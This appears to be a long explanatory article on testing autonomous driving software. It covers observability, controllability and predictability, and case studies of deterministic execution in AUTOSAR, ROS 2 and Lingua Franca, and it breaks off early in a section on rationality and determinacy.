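# Testability, observability and predictability of autonomous driving software

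## What testability, observability and predictability mean in driving software

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Testability is how easily tests can reveal the system's faults. It depends mainly on observability and controllability. Observability is how well someone can work out the system's internal state from what it outputs or records. Controllability is how easily a tester can bring the system into a chosen state through its inputs. Predictability is a looser term for how well someone can know the system's behaviour or timing in advance. Engineers use it in at least four senses, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not in another.

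### From sensor data to steering and braking

In the traditional modular design, engineers split the driving software into parts that pass defined messages to one another. The software repeats roughly the following cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) deliver raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction assigns each object one or more paths it may take over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that keep the ego vehicle (the vehicle running the software under test) clear of those objects and on its route. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

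The messages between the parts make this design easier to test. If perception reports a cyclist 22 metres ahead, an engineer can compare that report with what was actually there. The engineer can also feed planning an invented cyclist and watch how it responds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits modular software with a clear objective for each part and with failures that are fairly easy to interpret, but identifies brittle interfaces as a drawback. A team may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the list of objects leaves out much of what was in the original images. A cyclist's glance over the shoulder is useful to a planner, for example, but the planner receives it only if the message includes a field for it.

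An end-to-end model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving path or commands. The simplest version takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle, and it is trained to match what human drivers did. The same view of a junction is compatible with turning left, turning right or going straight on, so researchers added the route command as an input. Current models are often more structured. Many, as Guan and colleagues point out, keep internal maps of the surroundings or grids of occupied space, and they count as end-to-end because their developers train these structures around the final driving plan. Some developers also train the network on side tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes as a way to make the model more robust and easier to interpret.

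Modular and end-to-end designs are more similar than their names suggest, but one difference matters for testing. In strictly modular software, the planner uses only the messages it receives. In an end-to-end model with a detection side task, an engineer can read out the detections, but the network may have computed its path from other internal values. A correct detection of a pedestrian therefore does not prove that the network accounted for the pedestrian when it computed the path.

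Testers of either design use the same few concepts. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is designed for, and it defines what the tests have to cover. A scenario describes a traffic situation, including the road layout and moving objects, in which the ego vehicle has to drive. The test oracle is the rule or procedure for deciding whether the vehicle passed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts driving on public roads, where nobody controls the traffic and rare situations seldom occur, with tests built around critical scenarios. It also requires any test to have objective criteria for passing and results that others can reproduce.

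Industry has largely adopted the scenario approach. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, who said they draw scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded drives and synthetic generation. Their measures of success included collisions, interventions and comfort. A collision is an easy test oracle, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether the vehicle braked uncomfortably late for a cyclist.

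### Where the definitions come from

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the terms observability and controllability in control theory around 1960, for systems described by linear equations. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state, and controllable if inputs can steer it into any state.

A car on a straight road illustrates observability. Its state is its position and speed, and its input is acceleration. If the only instrument is a speedometer, two cars that start 100 metres apart at the same speed and accelerate identically will always give identical readings, so position cannot be calculated from them. With a position sensor instead, the system is observable, because speed can be calculated from successive positions. Kálmán's theory provides a mechanical check for observability. If the state changes as x′ = Ax + Bu and the instruments read y = Cx,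 the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, where n is the number of state variables. The car has two state variables, so the position sensor passes with rank 2 and the speedometer fails with rank 1. The car is controllable with either instrument, since the accelerator and brake can bring it to any position and speed given time.

Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, redefined observability and controllability for software. In Freedman's formal definition, a function is observable if different outputs can come only from different inputs, which means that the output depends only on the stated inputs. A function that multiplies its input by a variable stored elsewhere in the program is not observable. Given the input 3, it returns 0 when the stored value is 0 and 6 when the stored value is 2, so a tester who knows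 only about the input sees the same test give two answers. A function is controllable if, for every output value its specification allows, some input produces that value. A function that returns the remainder after division by 3 is not controllable if its specification allows any non-negative whole number, because no input makes it return 7.

Freedman's observability is therefore close to what engineers now call determinism, the property that the same starting state and inputs always give the same execution. Kálmán asked whether an outsider can infer the hidden state, while Freedman wanted that state made an explicit input that the tester can set. The measure of the work this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of the added inputs, which is equivalent to the number of extra yes-or-no inputs. For a small calendar program that needed two days, two months and a year as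 explicit inputs, that is log₂(31 × 31 × 12 × 12 × 300), or about 25.

Concurrency is the most relevant case for vehicles, because driving software consists of many tasks that read and update the same data. Freedman describes two such tasks. Each behaves well when it runs alone. When they run together, the result depends on which task goes first, and the program is neither observable nor controllable until the tester can also control the order of events, for example by making a global clock one of the inputs.

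Freedman also ran an experiment in which eight students built and tested a text formatter. The four who worked from a specification written to be testable took 27 per cent less time than the other four, after adjusting for each student's speed on an earlier task. This is weak evidence, because the gap shrinks to about 15 per cent without one slow student in the comparison group.

In 1994 the testing specialist Robert Binder called controllability and observability the "two key facets" of testability, which is how most engineers know the idea. Schrammel (2020), in *How Testable is Business Software?*, quotes Binder's reasoning that a tester must control the input to be sure what caused an output, and must see the output to be sure what the software did with the input. Schrammel adds that controllability suffers when software is non-deterministic, and lists causes including network traffic,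 the system clock, random number generators and multi-threading. Schrammel analysed 40 open-source Java projects for business and data processing, with about 8 million lines of code, and classed 21 per cent of the lines as not testable in small units. Driving software typically has every cause on Schrammel's list, all operating at the same time.

*A survey on software testability* (Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan, 2018) mapped 208 papers, the oldest from 1982. The two factors mentioned most often were observability, in 101 papers, and controllability, in 82 (or 86, by another count in the same survey), ahead of complexity and coupling between parts. To improve testability, 22 papers proposed restructuring code, 21 proposed ways to improve observability and 12 proposed ways to improve controllability. Adding assertions, which are checks inside the code that raise an alarm when a value breaks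 a stated condition, was also common.

These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are weak evidence of how much each remedy helps. The programs studied were also mostly small. A large share of the papers worked with systems of at most 12,500 lines, and only 20 dealt with real-time systems. In a distributed real-time system, the tester must observe every significant event in its true order and timing without disturbing that timing. This requirement from the real-time work applies directly to driving software. Extra logging takes processor time, so a vehicle that records more about itself may behave slightly differently.

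### Predictable and observable to whom

Much of the disagreement about driving software comes from people using "predictable" for different things.

An engineer debugging a test usually takes predictability to mean repeatable execution, where software run again from the same state with the same inputs does the same thing. A real-time specialist takes it to mean bounded timing, where there is a known upper limit on delays such as the one between a camera frame and the brake command that depends on it. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers nearly 14 metres a second, so an unexpected extra delay of a fifth of a second means it travels almost 3 metres further before braking.

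A handful of test results can support a claim about the whole ODD only if the software behaves similarly in similar situations. According to slides from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (2024), physical systems tend to be continuous and monotonic, so that small changes have small effects and increasing a cause increases its effect, while digital decision systems need not be either. For example, a brake that stops a car in time from 60 km/h will also do so from 50, but software that passes a test at 60 may fail it at 50 if the lower speed causes some internal value to cross a threshold.

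Pedestrians and other drivers want to be able to anticipate what a car will do. For example, a person at a crossing wants to be able to tell from the way a car slows whether it is going to stop.

Driving software can easily have one of these properties without the others. Deterministic software may brake hard for the same harmless shadow every morning, which is perfectly repeatable but confuses the driver behind. It may also treat two nearly identical images quite differently, because determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. And a vehicle may make sensible, consistent decisions that sometimes come too late.

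Observability also depends on who is looking. The engineer wants the internal messages, the timing of each component and the raw sensor data, which take work to collect. One practitioner in Song and colleagues' study described fitting vehicles with signal-capturing devices and special equipment for reaching internal signals before full-vehicle testing could begin. A regulator sees less, mostly what a company reports or hands over after an incident, and needs it in a form an outsider can check. The passenger sees a screen, perhaps showing the surrounding cars and people, and wants to know whether the car has noticed the child by the kerb. A system can serve one of these audiences well and the others badly. Below, "observability" on its own means observability to the engineer.

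### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a wet evening, and an autonomous vehicle brakes late and stops a few centimetres short of them. An engineer has to find out why it braked late and then show that the fix works.

The engineer must recreate both the street and the state of the software when the pedestrian appeared, including what it was already tracking, how busy its processors were and which messages were waiting. This is a matter of controllability. On a test track, the engineer cannot control much of this. Simulation offers far more control and a far better view of the internals but is less accurate, as RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* notes.

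The next question is which component erred, since several different errors look the same from outside the vehicle. Perception may have missed the pedestrian, or detected the pedestrian and then lost track for half a second. The prediction software may have predicted that the person would wait at the kerb. The planning software may have classified the gap as sufficient, or the brake command may have been correct but late.

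The engineer then needs the same result on a second run. Suppose the fault depends on timing and appears in one run out of ten. If the engineer makes a change that does not fix it, ten runs in a row will still be clean about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes 29 runs for this one fault in one scenario.

The properties can partly substitute for one another. One run may be enough if the software keeps a good internal record, because an engineer who sees that perception lost the pedestrian after a late message can look for late messages in every run, including those that ended well. A poor record matters less if the engineer can repeat the failure exactly and record something different each time, provided that the recording doesn't change the timing. If the record is poor and the run can't be repeated, the engineer knows that the failure happened but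 has little means of finding out why.

A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman imagines a car that trains among people in orange safety shirts. It may be learning to recognise arms and legs or only orange shirts, and it would pass a test at that site either way. The article also describes a Google network that could identify dumbbells in pictures only if an arm was attached. In *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) propose building observation points into the architecture of learned systems to help ensure that vehicles pass tests "for the right reason".

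### Why driving software does badly on each count

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) described five areas in which the usual way of testing cars is hard to apply to self-driving vehicles. They started from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics. In its development process, each type of test checks the product against a corresponding design or requirement document.

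An autonomous vehicle has no driver to fall back on. In an ordinary car, the driver catches many faults before they do harm, so under ISO 26262 a hazard that drivers can easily handle gets a lower risk rating. (The standard calls this "controllability", a word that has a different meaning in testing.) Without a driver, that lower rating no longer applies. The software must also handle all the unusual situations that people used to deal with, so testers have many more states to reach. The vehicle also loses an observer who would have noticed that something felt wrong.

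The requirements are complex, which causes the most trouble for the test oracle because nobody has a complete written account of good driving. Traffic law covers part of it and has exceptions, such as crossing a solid line to get past a fallen tree. The number of possible scenes adds to the difficulty. Ten features with five possible values each already give almost 10 million scenes, before counting any movement.

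Some of the algorithms are non-deterministic. A planner may try random paths and keep the best, and the software that carries messages between components may deliver them in a different order on each run. This is Freedman's concurrency problem in a much larger system, and it means the engineer with the missed pedestrian cannot count on a second run to reproduce the first.

Inductive learning, meaning learning general rules from examples, leaves engineers without the design specification that the standard requires them to test against. A trained network has training data instead, which do not define which regularities it should learn. The network is also hard to observe, because an engineer can read every number inside it without knowing whether it has learned to recognize people or orange shirts. In 2016 these problems mainly affected perception. With end-to-end models they also affect planning.

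Finally, the vehicle has to keep operating after a failure. A conventional driver-assistance function can switch itself off and rely on the driver, but an ADS that loses a sensor on a motorway must keep driving, at least until it reaches somewhere safe to stop. Testers then need to check each scenario with and without failures, at different moments and in different components. They also need a way to cause failures on demand, for which Koopman and Wagner recommend fault injection.

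In 2016 they expected certifying the most complex algorithms to be very hard, but thought it feasible to pair those algorithms with simpler monitoring functions that existing safety methods could handle, and to deploy vehicles in stages, starting with easy conditions. Similar difficulties remain ten years later. Song and colleagues found that confidence in test results is still weakened by doubts about the choice of scenarios, the fidelity of simulation, test execution and observability, and when the evidence is sufficient. Their nine interviews cannot establish how common each problem is, but they show that carmakers and suppliers in several countries still encounter them.

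### Five views and three questions

Engineers and researchers have responded to these difficulties in five main ways. Some would remove the accidental variation so that software runs the same way every time. Others put more weight on keeping decisions consistent between similar situations, so that passing a hard test is good evidence about easier ones. Developers of end-to-end models accept internals that are harder to read in exchange for driving skill learned from very large amounts of data. A fourth group largely sets the internals aside and judges vehicles by their driving record, as an insurer might. A fifth group asks for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

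Views differ on whether simulated tests are repeatable and their results carry over to the road, whether engineers can trace and reproduce a fault after it happens, and whether such weaknesses are what holds back adoption.

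## The case for software that runs the same way every time

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants driving software to be deterministic unless its designers have a reason to make it otherwise. Christian Menard, Marten Lohstroh, Harun Teper and others have worked with Lee to develop this idea for cars and robots. They object to variation that nobody chose, such as the order in which a planner happens to handle two messages. If the planner's output depends on that order, passing a test shows only that one of the possible orders works.

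A deterministic program has one correct response to each input, so one run is enough to test that input. Menard, Chorlian and colleagues (2023), in *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using LINGUA FRANCA*, point out that a non-deterministic program may misbehave in only a small fraction of its possible executions, or only when the computer is under a certain load. They conclude that the execution model (the rules by which software runs its parts and passes messages between them) should exclude such variation by default, and that programmers who want it in part of the system should have to ask for it.

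Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on what one counts as an input. No camera delivers its frames at exactly the same instants twice, but software can still be deterministic if each frame's arrival time counts as part of the input, as it does for Lee's group. Given the same frames with the same arrival times, the software must then behave in exactly one way. Freedman (1991) similarly proposed turning the hidden influence into an explicit input that a tester can set.

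### A program that should print 3

AUTOSAR is an industry consortium that standardises automotive software. Its older Classic Platform serves fairly simple functions with hard timing requirements. Its newer Adaptive Platform is for functions that need a lot of computing, such as automated driving, and consists of separate programs that call on one another's services. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) begins with a small example in which a client program asks a server program to set a number, add to it and report the result. The client should print 3, but it can print any of four values.

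The client makes each call without waiting for the previous one to finish. By default, the server runs each call in its own thread, a sequence of instructions that the operating system schedules separately. Only one call can access the number at a time, but the scheduler picks the order. Suppose the number starts at 0, the first call sets it to 1, the second adds 2 and the third reports the value, which the client prints. In that order, the client prints 3. If the server adds, sets and then reports, or sets, reports and then adds, the client prints 1. If it adds, reports and then sets, the client prints 2. If it reports first, the client prints 0.

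A programmer who spots the problem can make the client wait for each reply, or restrict the server to one thread. Both cost speed, and in a real application with dozens of components the programmer may well not spot it. Menard and colleagues trace the variation in the Adaptive Platform to three sources:

- The standard suggests threads for the inside of each component, and threads make it hard to keep a program deterministic, especially as the code changes over the years.
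- It leaves undefined the order in which a component processes incoming messages, so if two clients call the same service, either may come first.
- It does not require messages to arrive in the order in which a component sent them, and even where they do, their travel time varies.

AUTOSAR offers a "deterministic client", a stricter way of programming a single component. It addresses the differences between runs that threads cause within that component. When several such components are connected, the messages between them can still make their behavior vary from run to run.

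### The brake assistant

The consortium also publishes demonstration software, and the most realistic application in it is a brake assistant. A camera program sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds to a second computer, where four components process it in sequence. Video Adapter receives the frame, Preprocessing finds the lane the car is in, Computer Vision detects vehicles in that lane and estimates their distance, and the last component decides whether to make an emergency stop.

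Each component keeps its latest input in a one-item buffer and checks it every 50 milliseconds, on a timer independent of the others. If two frames arrive between checks, the second overwrites the first. Computer Vision needs both the frame and the lane, so it can also combine the lane from one frame with the picture from another.

Menard and colleagues added code to count these errors and ran the same program 20 times, with 100,000 frames (about 83 minutes of video) in each run. The best run had dropped or mismatched inputs in 0.018 per cent of frames and the worst in 22.25 per cent, with an average of 5.60 per cent. The kind of error also varied. Computer Vision lost the most frames in most runs, but in some the losses were mainly elsewhere in the chain. They concluded that the errors apparently depended most on the offset between the timers, which is set by when each component happens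 to start.

A team that tested only the best run would have seen 18 errors, or one every four or five minutes. After the next restart, the same software might have lost more than one frame in five. A longer test would not have revealed this, because the offsets are largely set at start-up.

The demonstration was not meant for real cars, and a careful production team might avoid one-item buffers with unaligned timers. The experiment also counted faulty inputs rather than wrong braking decisions. Many lost frames would be harmless, since another follows 50 milliseconds later, when a car at 50 km/h has moved 70 centimetres. But the experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that start-up timing, which test scripts rarely specify, can matter more than anything the tester controls.

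### The same trouble in ROS 2

ROS 2 is widely used open-source software that lets the parts of a robot or vehicle exchange messages. Autoware, the best-known open-source driving software, runs on it. Each component, called a node, publishes messages on named topics. Other nodes subscribe to a topic with a callback, a function that runs when a message arrives. Callbacks can also run on a timer.

Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, describe three causes of variation that closely resemble those in AUTOSAR. Within a node, the order of callbacks depends on when messages arrive. Between nodes, data that reach a planner by two routes may arrive in either order, depending on computing times and network delays. The timers of different nodes are also not aligned, so their offsets depend on start-up, as in the brake assistant.

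The rules ROS 2 uses to pick callbacks can also produce unexpected behavior. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the standard scheduler collects a batch of ready callbacks and runs them all before looking for more. An urgent message that arrives just after the collection waits behind the less urgent work in the batch. A timer callback that falls more than one period behind misses a turn. These rules have changed between versions. Early releases handled timers outside the batches, and developers of a recent release have been moving towards first come, first served. Upgrading ROS 2 can therefore change the order of execution in an application whose own code has not changed.

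*Xronos* (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this in Autoware.Auto 1.0, which can park a car by itself. The vehicle interface publishes the gear on one topic and the speed on another. When the car drives forward, shifts and then reverses, the interface sends "drive", a forward speed, "reverse" and a backward speed, in that order. ROS 2 keeps messages in order within a topic but not between topics, so the planner may receive the backward speed when the last gear it received was still "drive".

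Bateni and colleagues ran the sequence 300,000 times for each of several realistic message rates. With no extra load on the computer, a test that checks for this contradiction passes 99.8 per cent of the time. Engineers call such a test flaky because it sometimes fails although nobody has changed it. At that rate, 100 runs in a row will all pass about 82 per cent of the time, and it takes about 1,500 runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 per cent. When they flooded ROS 2 with messages less than a millisecond apart, errors became about a hundred times more common.

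The developer has no good way to handle this contradiction within the planner. If the planner treats it as a fault, tests will occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the car. If the planner ignores it, it will also miss a car that really is rolling backwards in "drive".

### Putting events in order by time stamp

Lohstroh, Lee and others proposed a programming model in which programs handle events in order of their time stamps, regardless of the order in which they arrive. They call the model's components reactors and built a language, Lingua Franca, for connecting them. A reactor has private data, declared inputs and outputs, and functions called reactions, which programmers write in an ordinary language such as C++.

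Every event carries a tag, which is essentially a time stamp. A camera frame gets its tag from the computer's clock when it enters the system, and the tags alone then determine the order of events. By default, a reaction's output has the same tag as its input, however long the computation took. If a frame has the tag 10.000 seconds, the lane that a component finds in that frame also has the tag 10.000. A vision component can therefore require a frame and a lane with the same tag, and treat one without the other as an error. Lingua Franca's designers call the timeline of these tags logical time, as opposed to the physical time that clocks measure.

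When two events with the same tag reach the same reactor, its reactions run one after the other, in the order they appear in the source code. Reactions in different reactors may run in parallel because they share no data and cannot affect each other at that tag. The program can therefore use several processor cores without the result depending on which core finishes first.

When separate programs or computers exchange messages, a receiver that holds one message cannot be sure that another with an earlier tag isn't still on its way. Menard and colleagues solve this with three bounds. A component that handles an event tagged t must send its result by t + D on its own clock, where D is its deadline. The message then takes at most L to travel, and the sender's and receiver's clocks differ by at most E. The message therefore arrives by t + D + L + E on the receiver's clock. The receiver gives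 the message this later tag and waits until that time to handle it. By then, every message with an earlier tag has also arrived.

For the brake assistant they set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds for the four components and allowed 5 milliseconds for each of the three messages between them. All four ran on one computer, so E was zero. For a frame that reaches Video Adapter at time t, this gives the following schedule, in milliseconds:

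| Component | Starts on the frame at | Must finish by |
|---|---|---|
| Video Adapter | t | t + 5 |
| Preprocessing | t + 10 | t + 35 |
| Computer Vision | t + 40 | t + 65 |
| Emergency braking | t + 70 | t + 75 |

The longest delay from frame to decision is therefore 75 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels just over a metre. This excludes the camera's own delay and the time the frame takes to reach the second computer, because the frame gets its tag only on arrival. The decision also never comes much sooner, because the last component waits until t + 70 even if the others need only half their time.

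Not all of the 75 milliseconds is added delay, though. In the original program, a frame that reached a buffer just after a component had checked it waited almost 50 milliseconds for the next check, and this could happen at several points in the chain.

With these settings the brake assistant ran correctly and deterministically, and the conversion took only a few changes to the code. The deadlines were estimates, and the guarantee holds only if components meet them. If a component overruns, the program reports an error and the designers can decide what should happen next. They can also deliberately shorten the deadlines to get faster decisions, accepting occasional errors that they can see and count.

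### Waiting for late information

The rule makes components wait, which is sometimes the wrong thing to do. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a conflict between consistency, which means that the parts of a system agree on shared information, and availability, which means that the system responds promptly. As latency grows, a system must give up some of one or the other, and the paper's CAL theorem (for consistency, availability and latency) quantifies how much. Latency here includes computing time and clock error as well as network delay.

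Bateni and colleagues use a formula that shows the tradeoff between delay and up-to-date information for one sender and one receiver. The receiver must delay its own events by max(0, D + L + E − a), where a is the maximum age of the sender's information that the designer will accept. If D + L + E is 30 milliseconds, the receiver waits 30 milliseconds when the information must be fully up to date (a = 0), 20 milliseconds when it can be 10 milliseconds old, and not at all when it can be 30 milliseconds old.

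Whether software should wait or act at once depends on its function. Lee and colleagues imagine automated vehicles that agree on which of them may enter a crossroads. No vehicle should enter until all agree, even if a slow network makes them wait. But when the driver presses the brake pedal, the car must respond immediately, without waiting for a slow vision system to analyze the scene.

*Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) reduces the choice to one setting for each component. A component may move on to tag t as soon as all its inputs are known up to t, or when its clock reads t plus the setting, whichever comes first. In one example, an aircraft door must not open until a camera has confirmed that there is a ramp outside, so its setting is "forever". A component that has to react quickly gets a small value, which means a message may sometimes arrive too late. The program detects such a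 message and runs fault-handling code written by the designer. Plain ROS 2 would process the message in order of arrival, without detecting that it was late.

This kind of determinism requires synchronised clocks, bounded network latency and, in some places, bounded execution times, according to Lee's *More Deterministic Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Paladino and colleagues accept that latency bounds are hard to guarantee in most practical systems. When a bound fails, determinism is no longer guaranteed, but the engineers still find out.

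### Converting software that already exists

Hardly anyone will rewrite a working driving system in a new language just to make it deterministic, so much of the recent work is about converting existing systems. Bateni and colleagues converted Autoware.Auto to Lingua Franca by hand, except for the simulator and a coordinate-conversion library, and tried two ways of keeping messages in order. With a central coordinator that approves every step forward in time, the gear and speed messages arrived in the right order in all 300,000 runs, but the delay from sensor to vehicle command rose a great deal. With synchronised clocks and a 5-millisecond wait, there were no errors as long as messages were at least a millisecond apart, and the delay rose much less. They still describe this increase as "not negligible", but it hardly changed when they switched the ordering off, which suggests that most of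 it came from the rest of their new software.

In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich put all the nodes of a ROS 2 application into one process with one thread and a simulated clock. The clock advances only when every ready callback has finished, so a slow processor makes the simulation take longer to run but does not change what happens in it. To test this, they built an artificial application whose final state depends on the exact order and timing of every callback, and made each callback pause for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. They ran it 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 runs ended in the same state.

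The tests also included a real algorithm that estimates a vehicle's position from lidar data. Its error varied from run to run on some processors in ordinary ROS 2, and it lost track of the position altogether on the weakest one. It gave the same result in every run on every processor under RSLCPP.

Existing code usually needs no changes for this, only recompiling. However, a callback that waits for a reply will freeze the whole simulation, as will a loop of messages with no delay. Sagmeister and colleagues say RSLCPP is for research, debugging and automated testing, not for making deployed robots more deterministic.

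That restriction is important for Lee's argument. In a single first-come, first-served thread, the gear and speed messages would presumably arrive in the right order every time, so the test would always pass. The vehicle, running ordinary ROS 2, would still sometimes get them in the wrong order. If the software runs repeatably in the test but not on the road, the test covers only one order out of many and may even hide a fault that a flaky test would have revealed. To get the full benefit, the vehicle has to follow the same ordering rules as the test.

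In June 2026, Teper and colleagues presented a tool that reads the source code and launch files of a ROS 2 application, identifies its callbacks and topics, and generates a matching Lingua Franca program. The program calls the original callbacks unchanged. Data still travel through ROS 2, while small additional events fix the order in which the callbacks run.

The tool rejects applications that use certain features and reports where they occur. It does not accept two publishers on one topic, because a subscriber cannot fix the order of their messages. It excludes callbacks that block while waiting for another service, since these would stop logical time for the whole system. It also excludes applications whose structure changes while they run. It does not yet cover some other common features, such as ROS 2's "actions" for long-running tasks.

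They tested the tool in 20 runs of 60 seconds on the Autoware reference system, a benchmark with 24 nodes connected like those of the real driving software. The planner subscribes to six topics, so its callbacks form 15 pairs. For each pair, they recorded which callback ran first in each planning cycle. In ordinary ROS 2, the share of cycles in which a given callback ran first shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs for 12 of the 15 pairs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely from one run to another. Under Lingua Franca, the order of every pair was the same in all 20 runs.

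The results for latency, the time from the start of a lidar reading to the resulting vehicle command, are more mixed. Once the system had settled, average latency under Lingua Franca was 100.8 or 100.9 milliseconds in every run, while in ordinary ROS 2 it ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds, depending on the run. The worst single delay was about 102 milliseconds in both. ROS 2 did much worse only in the first few seconds, when the nodes were still finding one another and one command took almost 1.5 seconds.

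The deterministic version was slower on average than ordinary ROS 2 in each of the 20 runs. The delay comes from two timers, one for the lidar and one for the planner, which both fire every 100 milliseconds. Lingua Franca fires them at the same logical instant, so the lidar data always arrive just after the planner has started and wait almost a full period for its next run. In ROS 2 the offset between the timers depends on chance, and the wait is usually shorter. But Lingua Franca allows designers to set the offset. Starting the planner's timer slightly after the lidar's should remove most of the wait and keep the order fixed, though Teper and colleagues report no such run.

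*One Behavior, Out of Order*, published in November 2026 by Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues at Uppsala University, describes another method. Each callback reads its inputs at a set instant and publishes its outputs a fixed time later, regardless of when the computation runs in between. AUTOSAR's Classic Platform already supports this principle. A callback with nothing to publish sends an empty message, so the simulator can determine in advance which computations depend on each other and run independent ones in parallel.

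Running computations in parallel makes repeatable tests much faster. Simulating ten seconds of operation for 64 vehicles took 228 seconds when computations ran one at a time, and 1 second on 256 processor cores. The speedup is much smaller for a single vehicle, because on average only 3.7 of its computations can run at once. So far the method exists only as a simulator. The group says the final step is software that would preserve the same behaviour on the vehicle.

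### Objections

The most obvious drawback is the waiting. In a second experiment, Teper and colleagues sent data along two parallel paths to the same node, with a random computing time of up to 10 milliseconds on each. The delay became practically constant only when they allowed 20 milliseconds for the data to arrive. The typical delay was about 27 milliseconds with an allowance of 25, compared with about 10 with no allowance. Designers have to allow for the slowest case, so the waiting adds more to the average delay when computing times vary more.

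Determinism does not have to reduce throughput, however. In the 2023 benchmarks by Menard and colleagues, Lingua Franca was 1.86 and 1.42 times as fast as two popular frameworks that do not guarantee order. The benchmarks were general computing tasks with no real-time requirements, and the team was measuring its own language.

Another objection is that sensor timing still depends on the physical world. A frame that arrives a millisecond later gets a different tag, which may change the course of the run, and no drive on a public road will ever repeat exactly. Lee's group does not dispute this, but says that an engineer who has recorded the inputs with their tags can replay them and get the same execution. In simulation, the simulator itself must also be repeatable.

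Neural networks are harder to make repeatable. A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and in some operations the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Because of rounding, a different order can change the total. The difference is normally confined to the last few digits, but if a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its score is above 0.5, a change from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 is enough to make it miss one it reported in an earlier run. Lingua Franca can fix when the detector runs and which image it gets, but it does not control the arithmetic inside the detector.

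Huang and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof of determinism that the output of each callback depends only on its inputs. Sagmeister and colleagues got identical results from a multithreaded algorithm, but they ran it on ordinary processors. None of these teams measured how much results vary on graphics processors. This variation probably matters most for end-to-end models, where one large network does nearly all the computation and there are fewer messages to put in order.

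The evidence also comes largely from artificial workloads. In the Autoware reference system, each callback does about 0.2 milliseconds of meaningless arithmetic. This is adequate for showing that the order stays fixed, because the order is a matter of logic. It is of little use for estimating how much waiting a real perception system would need, because real computing times are far longer and change with the scene. It is also unclear how many real applications would satisfy the tool's restrictions. The most realistic test so far, the hand-converted Autoware.Auto, covered automated parking in a simulator. But the problem is well established. The Munich and Uppsala groups, which did not develop Lingua Franca, started from the same complaint about ROS 2, and the Munich group measured the problem.

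Finally, a repeatable decision can still be wrong. Menard and colleagues cite a study of bugs in programs written with Akka, one of the frameworks in their benchmarks. Faults that depend on the order of events made up 14.6 per cent of the bugs, second only to errors in the program's logic. The true share may be higher, because the study counted only known bugs and these faults are hard to find. Even so, about six out of seven known bugs had other causes. A fixed order of events would have made those bugs easier to reproduce but left most of them in place.

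Determinism also does not link the results of different tests, because it covers only identical inputs. Linking them requires two related properties, which Li, Sifakis and colleagues call determinacy and rationality.

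## The case for driving decisions that stay consistent between similar situations

Testers of driving software often assume that if the ego vehicle passes a difficult merge test, it would also manage the same merge with more room. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang argue that most test methods rely on this assumption and that it often fails for driving software. They call driving software rational if, whenever it passes a hard test, it also passes easier versions of that test.

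Coverage measures, which estimate how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests have exercised, depend on a different property. A car that brakes from 100 km/h to a stop passes through 80, 60 and 40 km/h on the way. A tester who counts those speeds as covered assumes that the car would also stop in time if the test began at 60 km/h with only the remaining distance ahead. That assumption holds if the software has what Li's group calls determinacy, meaning that if restarted from any point in a manoeuvre, it completes the manoeuvre the same way. Without these two properties, a passed test is good evidence only about the exact situation tested.

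Sifakis came to this problem from earlier work with David Harel and Assaf Marron on how to make autonomous systems trustworthy. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argued that traffic is too complex for traditional engineering based on mathematical models, and that purely learned systems are too hard to explain to be used in critical applications. That left simulation and testing as the only feasible way to assess a whole system. But existing testing theory also depended on models, because engineers use a model of the system to define what the tests should cover.

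### Defining rationality and determinacy

A test fixes the ego vehicle's starting state, q₀, and everything its surroundings do, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The software responds by driving through a sequence of states, q₀, q₁, …, qₙ. Li's group calls this sequence a control policy. For most of the argument, a state is a position and a speed.

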